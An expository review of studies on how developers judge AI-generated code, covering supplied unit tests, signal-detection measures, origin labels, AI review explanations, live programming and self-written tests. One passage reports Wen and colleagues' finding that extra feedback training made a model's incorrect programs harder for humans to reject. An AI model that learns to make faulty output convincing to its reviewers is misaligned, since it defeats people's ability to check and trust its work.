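# How developers check AI-generated code, with and without tests

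## What the studies measure and how tests could help or harm

AI coding assistants use large language models to turn requests in ordinary language into program code. Developers have to decide whether to use that code, as they always have with code written by colleagues. One of their main aids is the unit test, a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a chosen input and checks the result. Assistants can write unit tests as easily as programs, so AI-written programs now often come with AI-written tests. Researchers have studied how well people tell correct AI-written programs from incorrect ones, and whether tests improve their judgment or only make them more confident in it.

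A small case shows what is at stake. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, asked Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by the company Anthropic, for a function that turns a text such as "2-5" into the list of whole numbers from 2 to 5, and a single number into a list with one entry. Slightly shortened, and with its variables renamed, the model's answer was this:

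```python
def parse_range(text):
    first, hyphen, last = text.strip().partition("-")
    if not hyphen:
        return [int(first)]
    low, high = int(first), int(last)
    if low > high:
        raise ValueError("start is greater than end")
    return list(range(low, high + 1))
```

A unit test for it can be a single line:

```python
assert parse_range("2-5") == [2, 3, 4, 5]
```

The line is an assertion, a statement that must be true when it runs. The list on the right is the expected output, the result that the test treats as correct. The function returns that list, so the test passes.

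The code strips stray spaces and rejects reversed ranges, but it crashes on the input "-3" because it treats the minus sign as a range hyphen and then tries to read a number from the empty text before it. Whether the function is wrong depends on the specification, the statement of what the program should do. The request referred to integers, and −3 is an integer, so on a strict reading the function is wrong. Haeri and Ghelichi found similar gaps in the code of every model they tried. On eight small tasks whose descriptions leave out an edge case, two smaller Claude models wrote an incorrect function in 30 of 48 attempts. "Incorrect" here refers to functional correctness, which means doing what the specification asks. A functionally correct program can still be insecure, so experiments on insecure code written with assistants need their own measures.

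### Three arrangements

A developer can check an AI-generated function without tests by reading it, reasoning about it and running it on one or two inputs. They can also write their own tests or use supplied tests, which come with the code and are usually generated by the same AI.

Developers usually seem to check AI-generated code without tests. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, of whom 73.3% said they run the code and look at the output, 26.7% said they use unit tests, and 25% said they thoroughly read every line before running it. About 99% had at some time accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Scientists who program appear to use tests even less. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 written accounts of a single recent task, of which 52.8% mentioned running the code and 2.8% mentioned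 automated tests. The gap is wide, though these are recollections and people may leave out checks they think too ordinary to report.

To write an assertion, a developer has to specify the expected output, which normally means working out what the program should do on that input. A machine-supplied test already includes the expected output, so the developer can accept it without checking, even though the test may look identical to one the developer wrote.

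### Errors, confidence and scrutiny

Someone who must accept or reject a program can accept an incorrect one (wrong acceptance) or reject a correct one (wrong rejection). The detection rate is the share of incorrect programs that the person recognises as such. A person who recognises and rejects 60 of 100 incorrect programs has a detection rate of 60% and makes 40 wrong acceptances.

A high detection rate is not enough to show good judgement, since a person who rejects everything scores 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) deals with this by treating the checking of AI-assisted work as a problem in signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to give one of the answers. Let H be the detection rate, F the share of correct programs that the person rejects, and z the function that converts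 a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative criterion indicates a leaning towards rejection. For example, a hypothetical reviewer who rejects 80% of incorrect programs and 20% of correct ones has a sensitivity of 1.68 and a criterion of 0. A second who rejects 90% and 40% has a sensitivity of 1.53 and a criterion of −0.51. The second reviewer catches more incorrect programs because they are more inclined to reject any program, but they are slightly worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. If an experiment on tests counted only caught bugs, researchers could mistake a greater tendency to reject for a better ability to tell the two apart.

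Overreliance is narrower than wrong acceptance. It means accepting a machine's output when the available evidence should have led the person to reject it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for any acceptance of incorrect advice. By that definition, a developer overrelies even when nobody could have found the bug in the time allowed, which seems too harsh if the aim is to identify what the developer did badly.

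Many experimenters also ask participants how confident they are, but the answers mean little unless compared with accuracy. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49%, and felt about equally sure in both cases. O'Brien and colleagues found that researchers' confidence in their own checking had no reliable association with the kinds or number of checks they reported. It was associated instead with their confidence in the tool and in themselves. Some definitions of validation also rely on confidence. In their survey for *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) used an earlier definition of validation as "any behavior meant to increase user's confidence" that code matches intent. By that definition, glancing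 at a row of passing tests counts as validation, whether or not it could have exposed an error.

Scrutiny is the effort a person puts into checking code. Researchers measure it by how long the person spends, how much code they read, how often they run it, or how many tests they write. Less scrutiny isn't harmful in itself, because a developer may reasonably stop checking sooner if tests have already shown that the code handles ordinary cases. Only error rates can show whether the developer stopped too soon.

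Experimenters measure the effect of tests by comparing people who have them with people who do not. In a between-subject design, each participant works under one condition, so chance differences in skill between the groups can obscure the effect. In a within-subject design, each participant works under both conditions, and experimenters compare that person's performance with and without tests. The drawback is carryover from the first condition to the second. A participant who has just watched a test expose a hidden bug may read the next program more warily, even though it comes without tests. Experimenters therefore vary the order, as in *Is spreadsheet syntax better than numeric indexing for cell selection?* (2025), which randomly assigned each participant to one of the two possible sequences. Varying the order does not remove carryover, and *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*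 (2024), a review of 67 such experiments, found that only about 3% modelled it.

### Filtering and relaxation

Supplied tests can reduce wrong acceptances by filtering out some incorrect programs, which the person rejects after seeing them fail. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists among the preconditions of successful monitoring that people have access to the relevant cues and can notice them. A failing test is a cue that is very easy to notice.

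Passing tests may have the opposite effect, leading a person to read less, run less and accept the code sooner. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (2026) connects this worry to older research on automation, in which machines improved performance but also led people to monitor less, making it harder for them to step in when something broke. Evidence from software projects before AI assistants is mixed. According to *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023), earlier research associated continuous integration, the practice of automatically building and testing each change to a shared code base, with about one fewer review comment per proposed change. Reviewers may have been less careful, or they may have saved time on faults that the automated checks had already reported. Rahman and Roy (2018), in *Impact of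 Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, examined some 578,000 automated builds and found that successful ones were more likely to draw new reviewers into the discussion, perhaps because a pass sometimes signals that a change is worth a colleague's time.

So the direction of the net effect is an open matter, and a little arithmetic shows what it turns on. Let d0 be the detection rate without tests, c the share of incorrect programs that the tests catch, and d1 the detection rate for incorrect programs that pass. Suppose that people reject every program that fails. Without tests they wrongly accept a share 1 − d0 of the incorrect programs. With tests, a program must slip past the tests and then past the person, so the share is (1 − c)(1 − d1). Tests reduce wrong acceptances when

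(1 − c)(1 − d1) < 1 − d0

With the invented values d0 = 0.6 and c = 0.5, people without tests accept 40 of 100 incorrect programs. With tests, 50 of the programs fail and 50 pass, and people accept 50 × (1 − d1) of those that pass. That is fewer than 40 as long as d1 stays above 0.2. The tests would still help even if people's detection rate on passing programs dropped from 60% to 25%.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives the general form of this sum for doctors who read X-rays with a machine's help. The chance of a human error is the chance of error when the machine succeeds, weighted by how often it succeeds, plus the chance of error when the machine fails, weighted by how often it fails. Under the rule that people reject every failing program, the first term is zero.

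Rearranged, the condition is d1 > (d0 − c)/(1 − c). It depends heavily on c, and measured values of c vary widely. Haeri and Ghelichi had one model write tests under different instructions for the same 30 incorrect functions. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compared tests that five models wrote after producing faulty code with tests the same models wrote from the task description alone. The table combines their figures with the invented d0 of 0.6.

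| How the machine wrote the tests | Incorrect programs caught (c) | d1 at which tests start to help |
|---|---|---|
| From a short request, no further guidance (Haeri and Ghelichi) | 0 of 30 | above 0.60 |
| After writing the faulty code (Konstantinou and colleagues) | about 14% | above 0.53 |
| From the task description alone (Konstantinou and colleagues) | about 25% | above 0.47 |
| From a short request, told to cover edge cases (Haeri and Ghelichi) | 18 of 30 | above 0 |
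| From a full list of the specification's rules (Haeri and Ghelichi) | 30 of 30 | no incorrect program passes |

The rows come from different bugs, so they are not a ranking. Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately kept faults that are hard to expose, and the perfect score in the last row reflects easy tasks with unusually complete specifications. The spread still matters because it affects how much people can rely on the tests. If tests catch nothing, checking any less carefully is a loss, but if they catch at least as large a share of bugs as people would have caught unaided, people could accept everything that passes and be no worse off than before.

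The figure for tests written after the code is low because a model that has misread the task tends to repeat the mistake in the expected outputs. If it treats "2-5" as stopping at 4, both the program and the assertion will stop at 4, and the test will pass.

### Harder bugs or less careful people

d1 could be well below d0 even if the tests didn't make people careless, because the two are measured on different programs. The tests have removed some of the incorrect programs, and those that remain may be harder for anyone to recognize as incorrect.

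Detection can fall after tests are introduced even if people check just as carefully. In another invented example, people without tests would detect 80% of the 50 programs that the tests catch and 40% of the 50 that pass, which again averages 60%. With the tests and the same care, they detect 40% of the passing programs, 20 points below d0. Wrong acceptances drop from 40 to 30. The drop is only ten because people would have caught 40 of the 50 filtered programs anyway. It would disappear if people relaxed enough to lower detection among the passing programs from 40% to 20%, the same break-even point as before.

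Faults that survive testing are not necessarily harder for people to find. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) gave each possible fault a probability that a given checking method misses it. They assumed that, for any particular fault, two methods succeed or fail independently. Under that assumption, a fault that has escaped the first method is more likely than an average fault to escape the second exactly when the two sets of probabilities have a positive covariance, meaning that the same faults tend to be hard for both methods to detect. If tests are good at odd inputs and people are good at noticing that a program solves the wrong problem, the covariance could be negative, and people would find the surviving faults easier to detect than average. A person who only tries the kinds of input the tests already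 cover gets no such benefit.

Only a comparison on identical programs can separate the two explanations. The experimenter takes incorrect programs that pass their tests, shows them to some people with the tests and to others without, and compares detection rates. Since the bugs are the same, any difference must come from the tests' effect on the people.

In an example from radiology, *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines a computer aid that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Twenty readers judged 60 cases with the aid's marks, and 19 other readers judged the same cases without them. The readers without the aid correctly judged 90% of the cancers it had marked correctly, but only 46% of the cancers on images it had left blank. Since these readers never saw the marks, the gap shows that the cancers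 the aid missed were also harder for people to judge. Readers who had the aid correctly judged 21% of the cancers on the blank images. The further drop from 46% to 21% seems to be an effect of seeing a blank image, which is the counterpart of seeing a program pass its tests.

Readers were not randomly assigned to use the aid, and the researchers had picked cases so that it missed two thirds of the cancers, although the readers knew it as a sensitive tool. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to ordinary use. On healthy patients whose images the aid left unmarked, readers with the aid made fewer false alarms than readers without it (6% against 12%), which suggests that they had become readier to say that nothing was wrong. The effect was therefore not purely a matter of looking less. Alberdi and colleagues thought that some readers may have cut their search short and that others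 may have noticed an abnormality and then persuaded themselves it was nothing. A developer checking a program that passes its tests could likewise stop searching early or dismiss something odd.

### When the test is wrong

The calculations so far cover only incorrect programs, but a test with a wrong expected output also fails correct ones. On three small tasks with tricky rules, Haeri and Ghelichi found that tests written without the full specification wrongly failed correct code in 33% of checks, compared with none for tests written from the specification. In one case, a model-written test required a function for naming spreadsheet columns to raise an error when given 0, although the specification covered only positive integers.

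Suppose, as an invented example, that without tests a person would wrongly reject 10 of 100 correct programs. If a third of the 100 fail a mistaken test and the person rejects every program that fails it, wrong rejections rise to at least 33. The person might notice the mistake by inspecting the failing assertion, but they would have to check the test as well as the program. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) reports that in its experiment with TiCoder, a system that asks users to approve tests before it offers them programs, a user who wrongly approved a test lost every valid program at once.

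A wrong test can also produce a wrong program. Many coding tools run the tests, send any failures back to the model and have it revise the code until the tests pass. Haeri and Ghelichi observed this problem with a function that formats durations. The tests required "1h 0m 0s" where the specification required "1h", and the revision moved the code towards the wrong answer. When this happens, the user receives an incorrect program that passes all its tests.

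## Checking code with no tests: effects of labels, complexity and explanations

Whether supplied tests reduce wrong acceptances depends partly on d0, the share of incorrect programs that people catch without tests. This share varies with how hard the code is to follow, and perhaps with what people know about its origin and how much explanation comes with it.

### Complex code

In code review, developers read a colleague's proposed change before it joins the shared code base. On sites such as GitHub, someone can answer a reviewer's comment with replacement lines, called a revision, which others accept or reject with one click. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) suspected that this convenience leads people to rely on rules of thumb, especially when the code is difficult.

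In a between-subject experiment, Singh and colleagues had 385 participants each review a set of changes and decide whether to accept a proposed revision. The code had low or high complexity, and a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. Their analysis accounted for whether the revision was correct, and they call wrong acceptance "over-compliance" and wrong rejection "under-compliance".

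Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex (p < 0.05). The label had no statistically significant effect on their decisions or on how much complexity affected them.

Reviewers may wrongly accept more code because they have become worse at telling correct code from incorrect code, or because they have become readier to accept code in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers of simple code reject 60% of incorrect revisions and 20% of correct ones, for a sensitivity of 1.09. If complexity lowers the rejection rate for incorrect revisions to 40% and leaves the rate for correct ones at 20%, sensitivity drops to 0.59, which means the reviewers have become worse at telling the two apart. If the rate for correct revisions also falls, to 9%, sensitivity stays at 1.09 and the reviewers have only become readier to accept. A reviewer who can't tell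 whether code is right needs information, which a test may provide, but a reviewer who tends to accept difficult code may treat a passing test as one more reason to accept it.

The absence of a label effect is harder to interpret, because a between-subject experiment can easily miss a modest effect. If half of the participants saw an incorrect revision, and half of those saw the AI label, each label group would contain about 96 people. With acceptance rates near 50%, chance alone could then produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points between the groups. The experiment would probably have detected a very large effect.

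### What a label changes

Two eye-tracking experiments did find effects of telling people that AI wrote the code, though neither measured decisions to accept or reject it.

For *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, mostly students, three small Java projects. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had written parts of each project from prompts the researchers chose to produce mistakes. In a program for managing a zoo, for example, Copilot's code for creating a lion set the colour of its feathers instead of its fur. Participants had 20 minutes per project to check and repair the code, and could use Copilot while doing so. The researchers told 14 participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other 14 nothing about its origin.

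Participants who were told that a language model had written the code did better at checking and repairing it. They also searched more, used Copilot more and reported a higher mental workload. Those who were not told often failed to realise that a language model had written the code.

Closer reading may not explain all of the improvement. Participants who knew that Copilot had written the code used it more often, and Copilot may have written some of the better repairs. All participants also knew that they had to check and repair the code, whereas an ordinary reviewer first has to suspect that something is wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats the experiment as strong evidence for disclosing the origin of code, but notes that it used short fragments in a laboratory and that experienced teams reviewing large changes may respond differently. Copilot in 2024 was also much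 less capable at programming than current assistants, so knowing that it had written the code was a better reason for suspicion then than it would be now.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of labelling code as AI-generated from the effect of its quality. Their 32 participants, software practitioners with an average of seven years' experience, reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code in open-source projects before October 2021. The researchers added some faults and labelled certain passages as the work of a fictional chatbot, CodeForgeAI, varying which participants saw the label on each passage. They supplied no tests because they wanted to study how people understand and check code by hand.

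The researchers measured participants' fixation time and saccades. Fixation time is the total time the eyes rest on a passage, counting only pauses of more than 200 milliseconds. Saccades are the jumps between those pauses. Short jumps usually indicate detailed reading, while long ones usually indicate skimming.

The label increased fixation time by an estimated 39%, before adjusting for the particular passage. The 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the statistical model) was 9% to 75%. On the model's logarithmic scale, the estimate was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.56. The difference was negligible for very short passages, but reviewers spent about 15 seconds, or 60%, longer on one 25-line passage when it carried the label. The label made almost no difference to the length of the jumps (estimated effect 0.01, interval −0.07 to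 0.10). Khojah and colleagues also modelled carryover, which most software engineering researchers who use within-subject designs do not, and found no credible sign of it.

Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers took longer over labelled code without checking it more thoroughly. This assumes that the length of eye jumps is a good measure of thoroughness, which is debatable. A reviewer who reads a passage twice in the same way has arguably checked it more thoroughly, but only the fixation time would increase. The extra time may also have had little to do with distrust of AI. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used the prompt in their review. Some went back and forth between prompt and code to see whether the two matched, which they could not do for unlabelled passages. The study did not measure how many of the planted faults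 people found, so nobody knows whether the extra time helped.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the evidence on labels as mixed and dependent on the task and the outcome measured. The three experiments may not conflict, since a reviewer can look at labelled code for 15 seconds longer, still miss the fault, and accept the code as before. Khojah and colleagues could also detect small differences more easily than Singh and colleagues, because they compared the same people with and without labels instead of comparing separate groups. Tang and colleagues had only 14 people per group, but those people spent up to an hour on repairs and had far more opportunity to act on what they knew. Another possible reason for the mixed results is that labels are less informative than they used to be, because a developer in 2026 may assume that AI wrote most new code, labelled or not.

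### Choosing between two patches

A label did change people's decisions in an experiment on security patches, which remove weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, analysed responses from 79 master's students and 14 professionals. For each of four real weaknesses in Java programs, participants chose between a patch by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. They knew that both patches passed the relevant tests but could not run the tests themselves.

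After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one patch and a language model had written the other, then let them choose again. Participants switched in 32 of 186 cases (17.2%) when told they had chosen the model's patch, and in 12 of 186 (6.5%) when told they had chosen the human's. The odds of switching were about three times as high when the chosen patch was labeled as the model's (adjusted p = 0.004). Each participant faced both situations twice, so a general tendency to change one's mind cannot explain the difference.

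The students accounted for the whole difference. They switched in 19.0% of cases when the chosen patch was supposedly the machine's and 6.3% when it was supposedly the human's, while the professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases for each supposed origin. Fourteen professionals are too few to show that experience removes the bias. Participants did not mention the patches' origin in 271 of their 372 explanations of the final choice, but they switched in 25 of those cases. The supposed origin may have influenced some of them without their saying so, and others may have had second thoughts for different reasons.

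The researchers had checked that all eight patches fixed the weakness, so participants could not choose an incorrect one. The experiment therefore measured which of two adequate patches people preferred, and someone with no strong view can use the label to decide. People could prefer a patch because of its label and still be just as good at recognising incorrect code, which would fit the findings of Singh and colleagues.

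### Explanations, trust and accuracy

AI systems also review code, which gives the human reviewer a recommendation to consider along with the code. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) tested how much explanation such a recommendation should include. They recruited 34 online participants with programming experience and showed them nine proposed changes to a public collection of simple Python algorithms. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change.

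Every participant worked under three conditions, with three code changes in each. In one condition, they saw only the recommendation. In another, they also saw review comments giving reasons, which averaged 320 words per change. In the remaining condition, they saw the recommendation and comments and could also read explanations attached to the relevant code. After each condition, participants rated their trust in the system by answering seven questions.

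| What participants saw | Mean trust (out of 5) | Decisions that matched the project's own | Mean time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and comments | 3.77 | 89% | 148 seconds |
| Recommendation, comments and explanations in the code | 3.99 | 77% | 166 seconds |

Trust rose with the amount of explanation, but accuracy, measured as agreement with the project's actual decision, was highest with comments alone. After correction for multiple comparisons, participants trusted the fullest version significantly more than the bare recommendation, and they were significantly more accurate with comments than with the bare recommendation. The drop in accuracy from 89% to 77% could be due to chance (corrected p = 0.063), as could the differences in time.

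Even the clear improvement from 67% to 89% is hard to interpret, because the AI's recommendation always matched the project's decision. Accuracy therefore equaled agreement with the AI, and a participant who followed every recommendation without reading any code would have scored 100%. The comments may have helped people understand the changes, or they may have made people more willing to defer to the AI. The experiment could not detect overreliance because none of the recommendations were wrong. Gao and colleagues suggest a follow-up that mixes correct and flawed recommendations, which would separate the two possibilities.

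Participants always had an AI recommendation, so it is unclear whether the AI helped at all. The project's decision is an imperfect measure of correctness, because maintainers can reject working code for its style. A mistake in the randomisation paired some code changes with some conditions more often than others, so some of the differences between conditions may come from the code changes themselves.

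The fullest explanations may not have produced the most agreement because they gave participants more to object to. All the written responses that doubted the AI's reasoning or disagreed with it came from that condition. One person accepted a change that the AI had recommended rejecting, because the AI's argument seemed plausible but contradicted its conclusion. Such objections would help when the AI is wrong, but here every one counted as an error.

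### When a reviewer would lean on tests

None of these researchers compared people with and without tests, so their results only support predictions about what tests would do.

Reviewers will probably rely on tests most when code is hard to read. If people accept complex revisions because they fall back on whatever cue is available, passing tests are an easy one to use. This may do less harm if complexity has already lowered the share of errors that reviewers detect unaided. When tests catch 25% of incorrect programs, reviewers who detect 60% unaided must detect more than 47% of the incorrect programs that pass for tests and review together to catch more than review alone. If complexity has reduced unaided detection to 40%, that threshold falls to 20%. This assumes that tests catch the same share of incorrect programs when code is complex, which may not hold if models misread complicated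 tasks more often.

An AI label could make developers rely on tests more or less. In interviews after the eye-tracking experiment, one engineer told Khojah and colleagues that they would glance at AI code for anything absurd and otherwise "depend on the test cases". Another developer thought that AI code might pass its tests and "still be logically wrong". Khojah and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when a patch was labelled as machine-generated. So a label may affect where people look even if it does not change how carefully they check overall. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI revisions than human ones without further explanation, even when both had passed their checks.

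Experienced reviewers may rely on tests because they treat a pass as proof that the code is correct. In the security-patch experiment, professionals mentioned security in 27% of the explanations for their initial choice, compared with 49% for students, and they mentioned good coding practice more often. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals trusted the assurance that both patches had passed their tests, and so concentrated on other qualities. This is a guess based on 56 choices by 14 people. Such trust did no harm here because the patches worked, but with a faulty patch it would lead to the less careful checking that critics of supplied tests worry about.

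How the tests appear on screen could also matter. A message that all tests passed gives the reviewer a reason to accept the code and almost nothing to dispute, much like a recommendation with brief comments. Visible assertions, perhaps with comments, contain specific inputs and expected outputs that a reviewer can disagree with. If the pattern Gao and colleagues observed carries over, people will defer more readily to the message than to tests they can read. Some will want to run the code as well as read the tests. One participant who had seen the fullest explanations trusted the AI mainly on a gut feeling, but added, "I'd like to run the code and test it."

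## Checking code by running it and writing one's own tests

Running a program can answer questions that reading it leaves open, but the developer has to choose an input, see what the program does with it and decide whether that is right. Earlier studies had found that programmers more often check AI suggestions by reading them quickly than by running them, partly because running them takes longer. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether people judge code better when running it takes almost no time or effort.

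### A live display of values

Their tool, LEAP, is a Python editor with a built-in AI assistant, which ran on an OpenAI model from 2022. The user describes a function in a comment, and the assistant offers five versions of it in a side panel. Clicking on a version inserts it into the program. Boxes beside the code then show the values of variables at each line, for the input the user supplied. The boxes update with every edit, a technique called live programming. The comparison group used the same editor with a Run button instead of the boxes, so they had to add a print statement and run the program again to see an intermediate value.

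Ferdowsi and colleagues recruited 15 students and two professional engineers, and randomly assigned eight to the display and nine to the Run button. Everyone had ten minutes for each of two tasks, and each task came with five suggestions that were the same for all participants. One task was to find the most frequent bigram (two-letter sequence) in a string, returning the alphabetically first if several tied. All five suggestions for this task were wrong. The other task was to compute statistics about dogs of three sizes using pandas, a Python library for tables of data, and to fill each missing value with the average for dogs of that size. Two of its five suggestions were right.

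Each attempt ended in one of four ways. The participant submitted a correct solution, submitted an incorrect one without noticing the error, ran out of time while fixing a fault they had correctly identified, or ran out of time while still deciding which suggestions were good. The researchers counted correct submissions and unfinished repairs as successful validation, because the participant had judged the code correctly. They called an incorrect submission over-reliance and an unfinished judgment under-reliance. The label "under-reliance" doesn't fit well, since a participant who was still deciding had not rejected anything.

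Five people failed to validate code a total of six times, all in the group without the display. Three wrongly accepted a bigram function, and three ran out of time while judging the pandas code, with one person doing both.

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = .206 for each task). If three of the 17 participants were bound to fail the bigram task whichever editor they used, random assignment would put all three in the group of nine 12% of the time and all three in the group of eight 8% of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce a split this lopsided in about one experiment in five. Counting everyone who failed at least once gives five of nine against none of eight, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, but that comparison combines two different failures and nobody planned it in advance. Ferdowsi and colleagues conclude that people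 judge code more accurately when running it takes less effort. Their results suggest this, but 17 people are too few to establish it.

### The missed tie

This invented function has the same fault as the suggestions that people wrongly accepted:

```python
def dominant_bigram(text):
    counts = {}
    for i in range(len(text) - 1):
        pair = text[i:i + 2]
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
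    return max(counts, key=counts.get)
```

The function counts the pairs correctly, but when two pairs tie, it returns the one that appears first in the text. In "tctcgaga", "tc" and "ga" both occur twice, and the function returns "tc" when the answer should be "ga". The same pairs tie in "gagatctc", but there the function returns the right answer only because "ga" appears first.

The input that participants received contained a tie, so running the faulty code once was enough to produce a wrong answer. But the error was hard to recognise because nobody could tell at a glance which pair was the most common. Of the three people who accepted faulty code, one never ran it. The other two each ran one suggestion on the supplied input, saw a plausible pair of letters and stopped. They did not notice that other suggestions gave a different answer. One of them had relied heavily on the comments in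 the code, and the chosen suggestion opened with a comment wrongly stating that it resolved ties alphabetically.

Five of the eight people with the display found the fault by noticing that several of the counts were equal. The other three read the code or tried inputs of their own. In the group without the display, one person wrote the function from scratch. Five of the remaining eight found the fault, but only one of them did so by looking at intermediate values. The two people who ran the faulty code and accepted it had in effect run a test without an expected output to compare the result with.

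Participants also rated how confident they were that their solution was correct, on inputs they had seen and on inputs they had not. The table gives the median response to the statement that the solution was correct.

| Task and group | Inputs seen | Inputs not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram, with display | Agree | Neutral |
| Bigram, without display | Strongly agree | Agree |
| Pandas, both groups | Agree | Neutral |

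On the bigram task, the group without the display made all the wrong acceptances and was, if anything, more confident, although chance could explain the differences (p = .097 for seen inputs and .201 for unseen ones). The group with the display may have been less confident partly because everyone in it had found the fault, and some were still trying to fix it when time ran out. Median confidence was lower for unseen inputs throughout, so people seem to have understood that a successful run is weaker evidence about other inputs.

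### Ten minutes and a few tests

LEAP's users had an input to start from, but participants in the programming part of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had to come up with their own inputs. The researchers hired 20 people, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and had each judge ten practice programs. They kept ten, all experienced in Python, after removing those who cheated or were very careless, for example by rejecting a program because they had typed a test in the wrong format.

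A small model with 7 billion parameters wrote the programs to solve algorithmic puzzles. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its puzzle in the collection, an average of 34 tests. Participants had ten minutes per program and could write and run test cases. The researchers disabled copying so that nobody could paste the code into a chatbot.

In a pilot, participants wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all simple, without large numbers or complicated strings. In the main experiment, participants misjudged 31.3% of the initial model's programs and wrongly accepted 29.6% of the incorrect ones. Haste does not explain the errors, because they spent an average of 540 of the 600 seconds available. After the researchers trained the model further on feedback, participants wrongly accepted 47.9% of its incorrect programs, though they worked just as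 long.

The overall error rate averages wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so these people probably also rejected about three in ten correct programs. This is only an estimate, because Wen and colleagues calculated the wrong-acceptance rate on a narrower set of puzzles, those the model got wrong both before and after the extra training. All the participants could run the programs, so the experiment cannot show how much their own tests helped.

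The payment scheme also discouraged people from answering "unsure", which earned $2. A verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, so someone who thought both verdicts equally likely could expect $5 from guessing with full confidence. Real reviewers can ask the author a question or postpone the decision, so the error rates may be higher than they would be if people could do the same on hard cases.

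Participants' verdicts seem to have depended a good deal on easy cases. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the collection (r = 0.59) than with whether it was correct (r = 0.49). The first figure is close to the correlation between two participants' verdicts (r = 0.63).

### Why a few passing tests prove little

Let f be the share of possible inputs on which an incorrect program gives a wrong answer. If a person picks n inputs at random, the program passes all of them with probability

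m = (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose f is 5%. An incorrect program then passes two tests 90% of the time and 34 tests 17% of the time. If p is the chance that the program was incorrect before testing, and correct programs always pass, the chance that it is incorrect after passing is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

If code has a 50% chance of containing a fault before testing, two passing tests reduce that chance only to 47%, while 34 passing tests reduce it to 15%.

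People do not choose inputs at random, which can make them more or less likely to find a fault. Someone who thinks of ties can expose the bigram fault with one well-chosen string, but trying only short, ordinary inputs may miss a fault that affects most long ones. A second ordinary input adds little to the first, and a program that is too slow for large inputs will pass any number of small tests.

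Even a project's full test suite misses some errors. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) compared model-written versions of 212 changes to open-source projects with the human originals, and found that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code. Such suites at least contain cases that someone thought worth keeping, whereas two or three hurried tests usually cover whatever came to mind.

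### Testing habits with newer tools

Recent observations suggest that many people would not write tests unless asked. In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (Geng, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), 19 students spent an hour building a budgeting website with Replit, a service that writes the code from prompts and hides it by default. "Vibe coding" means building software this way without systematically reading the code. Of the students' 1,164 recorded interactions with their sites, 91.67% tested ordinary use and 2.23% tested edge cases such as negative amounts or empty fields. No student wrote or ran a unit test, although even the introductory course that nine of them came from requires students to write test cases.

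Besides neglect, faults in basic features may explain why students didn't do more testing with unusual inputs. About 61% of their prompts asked the AI to fix something, and Geng and colleagues suggest that many students never got past these faults. For example, a student has little reason to try a negative budget while the button for entering a budget doesn't work.

Experienced developers check code in more varied ways. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 of them use coding agents (AI systems that can edit files and run commands themselves) on tasks the developers had chosen. Five checked the results mainly through the program's interface, five on the command line and two by reading the changes. The remaining developer wrote his own code. Five of the 13 tested more systematically when they used agents, and one had the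 agent write tests for every change. The developers knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

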